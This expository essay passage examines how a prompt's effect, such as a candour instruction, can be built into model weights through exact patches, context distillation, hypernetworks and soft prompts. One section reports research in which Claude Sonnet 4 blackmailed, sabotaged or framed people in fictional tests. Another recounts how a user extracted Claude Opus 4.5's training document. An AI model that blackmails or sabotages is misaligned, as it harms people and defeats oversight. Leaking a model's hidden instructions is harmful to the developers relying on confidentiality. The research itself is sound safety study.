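Mazzawi and colleagues describe the translation and capital-city results as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals. The detoxification task is the closest to an instructed value, since it sets a rule for how the model should write. The patch removed toxicity as well as the prompt did, but its rewritten comments kept less of the original meaning, with a similarity score of 62.2 against 68.1 for the prompt.

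Candour installed this way may not generalise well. In the dictionary experiments, rewording the questions lowered accuracy from 100% to 83.3% even with only four entries, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the wording of the examples. A candour patch computed from conversations about investments might also weaken when a user describes a climbing route. A general rule may carry over better than a list of invented facts, but these experiments did not test that. Context distillation also aims to build a prompt's effect into the weights, but does so by ordinary training.

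### The claim that prompts work by gradient descent

A change in weights computed from a prompt sounds like training, and some researchers had already proposed that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its context, works in much the same way. For instance, a model given several film reviews labelled positive or negative can label the next one. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) suggested that the model's calculation amounts to gradient descent, which training uses to reduce errors in small steps.

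They began with linear regression, where the task is to find a matrix $U$ that predicts $y_i$ from $x_i$. With $N$ examples and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes $U$ by

$$\Delta U = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (Ux_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta U\,x = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i\cdot x)\,(Ux_i-y_i)$$

This has the same form as linearized attention, with $x$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the prediction errors as values. One attention layer with suitable weights can therefore perform one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only models on regression problems and found that the learned weights either matched these or behaved very similarly. They expected the finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general.

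In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning in GPT models as "implicit finetuning" and reported that it resembled actual fine-tuning in several ways on real language tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent does not show that language models do so. The experimenters trained the regression models on the same type of task they tested, while language models train on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, the query and key matrices in von Oswald's construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse.

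The order of the examples provides a more direct test. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its answers varied considerably, more than those of models fine-tuned with versions of gradient descent for which order does matter. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples also worked worse than putting them in the prompt. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

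Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues and found that one of their similarity measures was flawed, because two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on it. With a corrected measure, an untrained model, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on three of the five, so some resemblance may remain.

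They also point out that when a model processes a prompt, the effect on each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas gradient descent adjusts each layer using information from later layers too. A version of gradient descent that doesn't use later layers resembled in-context learning more closely on most measures, though the scores were still low.

The exact patches do not settle the dispute. If we add a prompt one token at a time, the patch for a given query changes a little at each step, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as steps of gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written this way with a suitably chosen error function, so the description matters only if that function is related to the task. In their regression experiments, the patches and real fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates, which suggests that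 the function is related to the task in that setting.

The gradient-descent account was built for prompts that contain examples. The instruction "Tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" contains none, so there are no prediction errors to reduce. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about prompts such as "Think step by step", which improve a model's answers even though they contain no examples.

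### Many patches for the same output

The patch in the two-entry example had to turn $(1,0)$ into $(1,3)$. That requirement fixes only its first column, so for any numbers $a$ and $b$ the following would do just as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\3&b\end{pmatrix}$$

All these patches have the same effect on "tickets", but when a token enters as $(0,1)$, the patched layer returns $(1+a,\,3+b)$, which can be any vector. Two patches could therefore produce the same warning about the lottery and different replies to the next user.

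Goldwaser and colleagues make the same point about full-sized models, where infinitely many updates would reproduce the output. They chose rank-1 patches spread over all the layers because these are small and easy to study, but they could also have confined the changes to the last few layers with little loss of accuracy. The location of candour in the patched weights would therefore depend on where the designer of the patch chose to put it.

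Dherin and colleagues call their updates "implicit" because the computer never carries them out. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise warn that a model can produce output equivalent to a procedure's without using that procedure.

The equivalence also holds for any prompt and almost any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. An instruction the model ignores can be rewritten as an exact change to the weights, and so can a user's request for flattery. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics which instructions a model will adopt as values.

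The argument that values have no location starts from the claim that any route can install the same behaviour. This result supports that claim exactly for one input at a time, but only approximately, and sometimes poorly, over a whole distribution of inputs. The exact patches also give a developer no reason to stop guarding the system prompt file, because computing them requires the instruction in that file.

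## Training a prompt's effect into the weights by context distillation

The reusable patches of Mazzawi and colleagues weakened when the wording of the questions changed. In context distillation, a developer instead runs the chatbot on thousands of conversations with the instruction about flawed plans in its prompt, then trains a copy without the instruction until it answers the same way.

### Matching a teacher that has the prompt

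Researchers call the model with the prompt the teacher and the model without it the student. Both usually start from the same weights $\theta$. As Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective, training looks for new weights $\theta_c$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a user's message and $y$ is a reply. A student trained on a single message may learn nothing that applies to other messages, so Charakorn and colleagues define internalization as training over many different messages.

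Developers have used context distillation for values from the start. Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic introduced it in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, so that a model would behave well without a prompt. In 2022 Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong applied the method to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in *Learning by Distilling Context*.

### Letting the student write the replies

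In this early work the teacher wrote the replies and the student learned to reproduce them, an arrangement known as off-policy training. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write instead. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The student receives a user's message without the prompt and writes a complete reply.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the message and the student's reply, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that reply.
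3. The program measures the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at each position, using the 256 tokens that the student rates most probable, and takes the average.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce this average.

Let $q_t$ be the student's next-token probabilities at position $t$ of a reply with $n$ tokens, and $T_t$ the teacher's. Averaged over users' messages and the student's replies to them, the quantity to minimize is

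$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,T_t)\right]$$

Ye and colleagues give two reasons for the change. One is exposure bias, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it has to continue in use. Suppose that before training, the student often opens with "What an exciting idea!" A teacher with the instruction about flawed plans almost never opens that way, so its replies contain almost no examples of following that opening with a warning. If the student still uses the opening after training on those replies, it has had little training in how to continue. When the student writes the training replies itself, some of them start with the opening, and the teacher's probabilities train the student to continue candidly.

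The other reason is the direction of the KL divergence, which reverses when $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Suppose the teacher encourages the lottery player 1% of the time and otherwise gives a warning, either bluntly or as a question, about equally often. Neither of the two students below can copy this exactly.

| | Blunt warning | Warning as a question | Encouragement | KL, teacher first (off-policy) | KL, student first (on-policy) |
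|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| Student B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

With the teacher first, student B scores better even though it encourages a bad plan 30% of the time, because this order heavily penalizes a student for rarely doing something the teacher often does. Putting the student first heavily penalizes doing what the teacher almost never does, so student A scores better. The order matters only when the student can't match the teacher, since a perfect match gives zero either way.

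Ye and colleagues tested both methods on two automatically optimized system prompts, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and the other for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
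| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In every row, the distilled model beats the prompted model it was trained to imitate. Ye and colleagues found the same with maths problems and games, and suggest that the distilled model benefits from training examples the original model never had. A higher score is welcome on a medical exam, but it also means that the distilled model does not behave the same way as the prompted one. If training made a chatbot more candid than its instruction asked for, that would not obviously be an improvement.

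On-policy training also disturbed the model's other abilities less. After the safety prompt was distilled into a small Qwen model, the on-policy version scored about four points higher on the medical questions than the off-policy version. On-policy training works best with a frozen teacher. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, accuracy reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's.

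In one of their experiments, training gave smaller models a benefit that the prompt itself did not, which bears on whether prompts and weights can replace each other. A model with eight billion weights wrote itself general advice on solving maths problems, and the advice improved its answers. The same advice could make smaller models' answers worse when placed in their contexts, but those models improved when they were trained to match the larger model with the advice in its context.

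### A network that produces the weight change

Ordinary distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI replace these runs with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network.

The target model processes the text once, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from each layer. It attends to them with a fixed number $r$ of learned queries, so a text of any length yields $r$ vectors per layer. From each vector it computes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$ in a LoRA correction. The hypernetwork splits a long text into chunks and stacks their corrections, so $K$ chunks give a correction of rank $rK$.

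Training the hypernetwork uses the distillation objective again, but over many texts at once, and it adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights $\phi$ while the target model stays frozen:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

For Gemma-2-2B, this training took about five days on eight processors and used about three million texts. Generating a correction for a new text then takes less than a second. On 100 reading-comprehension questions, the corrected model scored 87% without the passage of what the original model scored with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary distillation on 100 generated questions per passage reached 65% and took over ten minutes for each passage. On long documents, the corrected model reached 86% of the in-context score on one set of questions and about half on two others.

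Charakorn and colleagues also had the hypernetwork produce attention keys and values for 20 artificial tokens, which act through the context instead of the weights. These too let a model retrieve a number hidden in a long text. In another variant, the hypernetwork took its activations from a vision-language model that had processed a photograph. A text-only model with the resulting weight change then identified the object in the photograph from ten options 75% of the time.

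Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for internalization, but one of their tests gives reason for caution. They internalized the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the reading-comprehension questions without the passages. The original model, with that sentence in its context, scored 0.201. The model with the hypernetwork's weight change scored 0.096, and the one trained by ordinary distillation scored 0.211. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork, which was trained only on questions about the text being internalized, produces weight changes suited only to such questions. But most conversations have nothing to do with a standing rule. A user who asks for the capital of Peru should get the same answer whether or not the chatbot is candid about flawed plans.

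### Showing the model its old prompt again

A chatbot that has internalized the instruction about flawed plans should presumably behave no worse when it is given the instruction again. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this after on-policy distillation, in 14 combinations of task and model. Eight used medical and safety prompts like those of Ye and colleagues, four used hints for simple games, and two used general guidance for maths problems.

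In 8 of the 14 combinations, the original prompt lowered the distilled model's accuracy and made a substantial share of its correct answers wrong. Before distillation, the medical prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Wang and colleagues call this context-induced degradation. Of the questions the model answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it, a share they call harm. In the other six combinations, the prompt either still helped, a sign that the model had not fully absorbed it, or made little difference.

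The harm figures for games and maths need some care because the model chose its tokens partly at random in those tests, so some wins would turn into losses on a second attempt even with the same prompt. In the medical and safety tests, the model always chose the most probable token, so random token choice can't explain the harm there. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with only one training seed.

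They propose that a gap in the objective causes this. The student's probabilities are $q_x$ without the prompt and $q_{x,c}$ with it, and the teacher's are $T_c$. Distillation minimizes the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x\,\|\,T_c)$, which does not include $q_{x,c}$. Training can therefore change the prompted behaviour in any direction without raising this loss.

The two-entry layer that illustrated the exact patches has the same gap. With the instruction, the original matrix gave $(3,3)$, and the patched matrix gave $(3,3)$ without it. If the instruction returns while the patch is in place, the layer computes

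$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The instruction has now taken effect twice, once through the input and once through the weights. Whether real distilled models overshoot in this way is unknown, but a candid chatbot that did might become needlessly harsh.

An obvious repair is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt:

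$$(1-p)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x\,\|\,T_c)+p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{x,c}\,\|\,T_c)$$

where $p$ is the assumed chance that the prompt will be present. If both terms reach zero, the student behaves identically in the two cases. In practice they don't reach zero, and two distributions can each be fairly close to the teacher's and still far from each other. One might favour blunt warnings and the other warnings put as questions. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training before it slowly recovered.

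Their own regularizer, No-Context Anchoring, compares the student with itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x\,\|\,T_c)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[q_x]\,\|\,q_{x,c}\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most experiments. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats $q_x$ in the second term as a fixed target, so the term pulls the prompted behaviour towards the unprompted behaviour. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer or a candid one.

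The table gives four of the 14 combinations. Each pair of figures gives the percentages of correct answers or games won, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Task and model | Before training | Distilled | Harm | Distilled with anchoring | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0, 73.2 | 74.8, 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7, 75.3 | 1.6 |
| FrozenLake (grid navigation), Qwen3-4B | 65.6, 75.8 | 63.8, 52.6 | 41.2 | 69.5, 65.4 | 19.7 |
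| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B | 27.3, 27.3 | 51.0, 32.8 | 35.7 | 52.6, 53.6 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B | 0.0, 10.9 | 73.4, 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5, 70.1 | 13.3 |

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. Three of the games account for about two-thirds of the total reduction. The average reduction across the eight medical and safety combinations was 4.9 points. Anchoring failed most clearly in the last row of the table, where the prompt still raised the win rate by 13.1 points after plain distillation but lowered it by 4.4 points with anchoring.

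Wang and colleagues also compared the model's residual stream with and without the prompt as it processed the same reply, using 16 Sokoban puzzles. Ordinary distillation reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. With anchoring, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed above roughly 0.997 in every layer.

These results make "internalized" a stronger claim than developers usually test. The model must behave well without the prompt, and it must also show context invariance, meaning that it behaves the same way whether or not the prompt is present. Training and prompting for the same value is not unusual, since an operator who builds on a model trained for candour may well ask for candour in the system prompt too. Invariance is not enough by itself, because a model that ignored all system prompts would have it. It also doesn't cover how the model responds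 to a prompt that asks for flattery.

Charakorn and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect. Letting the model reread a document it had internalized slightly improved its answers on two sets of long texts. The two findings are compatible. A compact weight change probably loses many of a long document's details, so the model can still gain from rereading the text, just as the prompt still helped in some of the combinations Wang and colleagues tested.

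Removing instructions from training data can also change how a model uses other instructions. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of AI agents that had loaded written procedures, called skills, deleted the procedures, and trained models on the rest. The models learned to work without general-purpose skills. But Qwen2.5-72B also became less likely to load specialized skills that it still needed, such as instructions for a private system. The rate fell from 65.4% of suitable cases before training to 7.0% afterwards. Adding one intact transcript for every four edited ones restored it to 65.8%.

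### Distilling the reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has used a version of this method on values. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. The rate fell only to 15%.

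Next they had the model write its responses with a system prompt, then removed the prompt before training. The most effective prompt instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

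This is a simple off-policy form of context distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's text rather than its probabilities. The comparison with the first dataset is informative because both contained only good behaviour and datasets of equal size gave similar results. The responses differed in their explanations. Those written with the added prompt were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while those written without it often just passed over the opportunity. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model gains more from examples of good reasoning than from examples of good actions alone.

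All of this training data resembled the test, so it might have improved little besides the model's behavior on the test. The best dataset was quite different. It contained only three million tokens, and the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks for advice, so the AI's task is close to telling someone plainly that their plan has a flaw.

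The researchers split Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude draft and revise a user's question for each. Claude answered each question under a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in its context. A model trained on this dataset did as well on the blackmail-type scenarios as one trained on 85 million tokens of material that resembled them, and it did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

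The constitutional documents and stories instead put a description of the desired character directly into the training text. About 12,000 of the stories showed AIs handling difficult conversations with composure, setting boundaries and thinking through decisions. Adding these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many described ordinary conversations and none was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

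Kutasov and colleagues report that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. This is some evidence that training a model on documents about its values teaches more than recitation. But the models differed in how much of this material they had trained on, and more training could improve recall and conduct separately. Some of the other findings suggest a gap between knowing the values and adopting them. Reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

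### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, recounts that the output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss suspected the model had made it up, but when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthesis. He then had several instances of the model reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. The resulting text was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's character, its priorities and its relation to Anthropic.

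Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed in early December that the text came from a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said most extractions were "pretty faithful to the underlying document" but not always completely accurate. Anthropic published the constitution the following month. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) identifies it as the document that staff had called the "soul" doc.

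In an interview on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Askell describes three uses of the constitution in training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Some training teaches the model what the document contains. For supervised learning, the model invents conversations to which the constitution is relevant, then works out a response with the full text in its context. In reinforcement learning, the model again has the full text and judges which of several responses fits the constitution best, and that judgement becomes the reward.

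The second use is context distillation with the whole constitution as the prompt. In the third use, only the grader gets the prompt, and the model being trained receives only the scores. Anthropic also says that Claude's rankings and responses can be used to train future versions, so how one model interprets the constitution can affect later models.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on explained values generalizes better than training on bare rules, because even narrow training can affect the model's picture of what Claude is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the user, might generalize to caring more about protecting itself. A rule to point out flaws carries a similar risk if the model trains on fault-finding that helps nobody.

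### What verbatim recall shows

Since the document was not in the system prompt, Weiss's extraction shows that the weights held enough information to reproduce most of it. The ten matching outputs alone could not show that the text was real, because a model set to choose the most probable token every time would repeat an invented text just as consistently. The conclusion therefore depended on Askell's confirmation.

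The extraction also weakens one reason for moving instructions out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues mention that a prompt kept in context may expose sensitive instructions to users. Anthropic found that training on a document's text does not remove that danger. Distillation in the strict sense should be safer, because the student trains only on replies, not on the prompt.

However, recall is poor evidence about where Claude's values are held. A model can reproduce the text of a law without obeying it, and the weights that hold the constitution presumably also hold many manifestos that Claude does not follow. The advice dataset suggests that a model can also follow a text without being able to recite it. The model that wrote the answers had the constitution in its context, while the model in training saw the finished conversations without the constitution, and its conduct still improved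 greatly.

Claude's ability to recite the constitution and its tendency to behave as the constitution describes could therefore depend on different parts of the weights. If so, a developer who removed the ability to recite the document might not make Claude any less candid, and an attacker might remove Claude's candour while leaving it able to recite the passages about speaking frankly.

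## Learned prompts and optimized images that steer an unchanged model

Developers can train the prompt itself and leave the model's weights unchanged, instead of training a prompt's effect into the weights. To make a chatbot candid, they would train the prompt on conversations in which an assistant points out flaws in users' plans.

### What prompt tuning and prefix tuning train

Both methods date from 2021. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant trained a soft prompt, a few vectors in place of word embeddings, at the start of the input. If $P$ stands for these vectors, $x$ for a user's message and $y$ for the desired reply, training minimizes the average surprise of the reply:

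$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid P,x)\big]$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and the same $P$ precedes every message. The training algorithm has to trace errors back through the whole model to adjust $P$, so a developer with only a chat window cannot use this method.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained separate keys and values in every layer for later tokens to attend to. Because the model computes nothing at the prefix positions, these keys and values need not be ones that any input vector could produce, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains. Li and Liang ranked text prompts as the least expressive, followed by trained embeddings and then full prefixes. Longer prefixes worked better up to 200 positions for summarizing articles, but only up to 10 for describing tables in words.

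Both methods can adjust as few numbers as LoRA does. The table shows how many each would adjust in GPT-3, which has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 entries.

| What the developer trains | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 8 vectors | 98,304 |
| LoRA at rank 4 on one attention matrix | 98,304 |
| Prefix of 8 positions in every layer | 18.9 million |
| LoRA at rank 4 on two attention matrices in every layer | 18.9 million |
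| All the weights | 175 billion |

Equal counts do not make the methods equally powerful, because a prompt can act on the conversation only through attention.

### What a prefix can do in one attention layer

Suppose that in some layer the token "tickets" gives 0.7 of its attention to "savings" and 0.3 to "lottery". A developer adds a one-vector prefix. The softmax divides every token's score by the total of all the scores, and the prefix increases that total. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the other two shares fall to 0.35 and 0.15, but their ratio is still seven to three.

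In general, if the shares without the prefix are $a_s$, the tokens' values are $v_s$, and the prefix has value $u$ and takes a share $\alpha$, the layer's result is

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_s a_s v_s+\alpha u$$

So the prefix shrinks what the layer would have computed without it and adds a multiple of a fixed vector $u$. The multiple varies from token to token because $\alpha$ depends on how well each token's query matches the prefix's key. If "savings" has the value $(1,0)$, "lottery" $(0,1)$ and the prefix $(0,2)$, the result changes from $(0.7,0.3)$ to $(0.35,1.15)$.

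A longer prefix is more flexible because different tokens can match different prefix keys. The added vector is then a weighted average of the prefix's values, with weights that depend on the token. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi analysed the general case, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) later described it as rescaling the original attention result and adding biases that depend on the query.

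A prefix of any length cannot make this layer attend more to "lottery" than to "savings", but a change to the query or key matrices can. Written system prompts and images have the same limit because they also enter attention as extra keys and values. The limit applies only within a single layer. The prefix changes the vector for "tickets", and the next layer computes its query from that vector, so the ratio of attention between the two words can change in later layers.

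The prefix also shares the model's attention with the conversation. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* points out that the prefix's share tends to be small when the input is much longer than the prefix. A soft prompt for candour might therefore have less influence late in a long conversation than at the start, unless training included long conversations.

### Proofs that a prompt can produce any behaviour

Several theorems seem to show that the right prompt can make a model do anything. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) studied sequence-to-sequence functions whose outputs change at no more than a fixed rate as the inputs change. They proved that, for any error tolerance, a single transformer can approximate all of these functions if it is given the right soft prompt for each one.

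Their proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid. In the simplest case, a function takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns another, and the grid has ten values for each. There are then $10^{10}$ possible functions, and a prompt of ten numbers, each with ten possible values, is enough to give every function its own prompt. The transformer in the proof has layers that map each combination of prompt and input to the right output, so in effect it already contains all the functions and the prompt selects one.

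Later constructions are smaller. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough if the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length. The construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only eight layers with at most eight heads, but it replaces the simple nonlinear function in the first layer with a specially designed one.

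These theorems show that there is a transformer that prompts can steer to any function in the class. A developer wants to know what prompts can do with one particular transformer, whose weights came from pretraining. The theorems don't settle that, because a particular transformer's output may not depend on its prompt at all. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that training isn't guaranteed to produce weights the same as, or even close to, those in the proofs.

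Hsu and Lai avoid specially chosen weights by using random ones. Their network has a single attention layer and no training at all. It receives a point $x$ and returns one number, and the aim is to make that number close to $f(x)$ for a chosen function $f$. They take $n$ sample points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$ and start from a standard way of estimating $f$, a weighted average in which nearby samples count for more:

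$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-|x-x_i|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-|x-x_i|^2/2h^2}}$$

The number $h$ sets how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. Attention is also an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai choose one prompt vector for each sample such that its match score with $x$ gives the right weight and its value gives $y_i$. Each vector has to satisfy a few linear equations, which almost always have a solution when the model's weights are random and the vectors are long enough. They also raise all the prompt's match scores by a constant, which makes $x$'s attention to itself negligible.

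In the proof by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, the weights contain every function and the prompt selects one, whereas in Hsu and Lai's the prompt stores the function itself, one sample per vector, and the weights contain nothing about it. A real chatbot with a candour prompt is presumably closer to the first case, since a single short sentence could not store the right reply to every plan.

Storing everything in the prompt also requires many vectors. For functions of one variable with a limited rate of change, Hsu and Lai's average squared error falls roughly as $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of vectors, so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many. With ten variables it falls as $n^{-1/6}$, and the same improvement takes a million times as many. The vectors also have to become longer. The theorem covers one attention layer, one input token and one output number, a much simpler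 setting than a conversation.

### Tasks that prompts cannot reach

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved that prompting a fixed transformer can fail on as few as two examples. Suppose one message ends with "lottery tickets" and another with "concert tickets", so that "tickets" is the last token of both. In a transformer with one layer, the prompt's contribution to the vector for "tickets" has the same direction in both cases, because that direction depends only on the prompt and the token. Only the contribution's strength relative to the rest of the message can differ. The researchers constructed pairs of examples that share a last token but whose correct outputs need contributions in incompatible directions, so no prompt of any length can produce both outputs.

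Retraining the MLP can overcome this limit of prompt tuning, because the two vectors already differ when they reach the MLP. In experiments with ten-entry vectors, the error of prompt tuning stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Fine-tuning the MLP and applying a rank-2 LoRA correction each brought the error almost to zero.

The proof for deeper models needs stronger assumptions. If no layer magnifies differences between its inputs, different inputs always produce different outputs, so no prompt can make the model answer two of them identically. Large prompt vectors make that condition easier to violate. When the researchers tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, its overall size kept growing until the training error levelled off, which fits the idea that training has to violate the condition.

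Text prompts face further limits because they can use only the tokens in the vocabulary. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that deciding whether a text prompt of reasonable length can bring a transformer's error on a task below a given level is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, and no search is needed when a short English sentence is enough to make a model candid.

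Their other results concern length. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's later parts, because the model attends to more and more of its own text as it writes. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers, so no short prompt can produce some of those answers. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question's share of attention becomes so small that the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. The theorems do not give the length at which a prompt becomes too long in a real model, but it is probably very large, since commercial chatbots answer short questions under system prompts thousands of tokens long.

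Yu and colleagues also calculated how many test examples a developer needs to trust a prompt chosen by testing many candidates. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula requires about 94,000 examples to give 95% confidence that the success rate in the tests is within ten percentage points of the true rate. A prompt written before anyone looked at the tests needs fewer than 200 by a standard bound. The larger number is a worst-case guarantee, but an automatically optimized prompt still needs more testing than a handwritten one, because the search may have found wording that happens to suit the test conversations.

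#### Prompting as evidence about the task

None of this indicates which behaviours a pretrained model can adopt from a prompt. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer an account based on Bayes' rule. Training a network to predict sequences from many different tasks makes it behave approximately as if it held a probability for each task $\tau$ and updated these probabilities as it processed the context:

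$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\int P(\text{next}\mid\tau,\text{context})\,P(\tau\mid\text{context})\,d\tau$$

A prompt supplies evidence about the task. If the desired behaviour is a single task that pretraining covered, a long enough prompt can make the model assign nearly all its probability to that task. If the behaviour is a mixture of tasks or something substantially new, there may be no prompt that produces it.

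Genewein and colleagues tested this with small networks that they trained on sequences of coin flips, where every sequence came from a coin with a different, randomly chosen bias. The ideal predictor for such data gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

$$\frac{\text{heads so far}+1}{\text{flips so far}+2}$$

They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors with 128 entries each made the predictions optimal, and none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did as well. The vectors are unlike any of the inputs used in training, and they can put the network in states that no sequence of heads and tails would produce.

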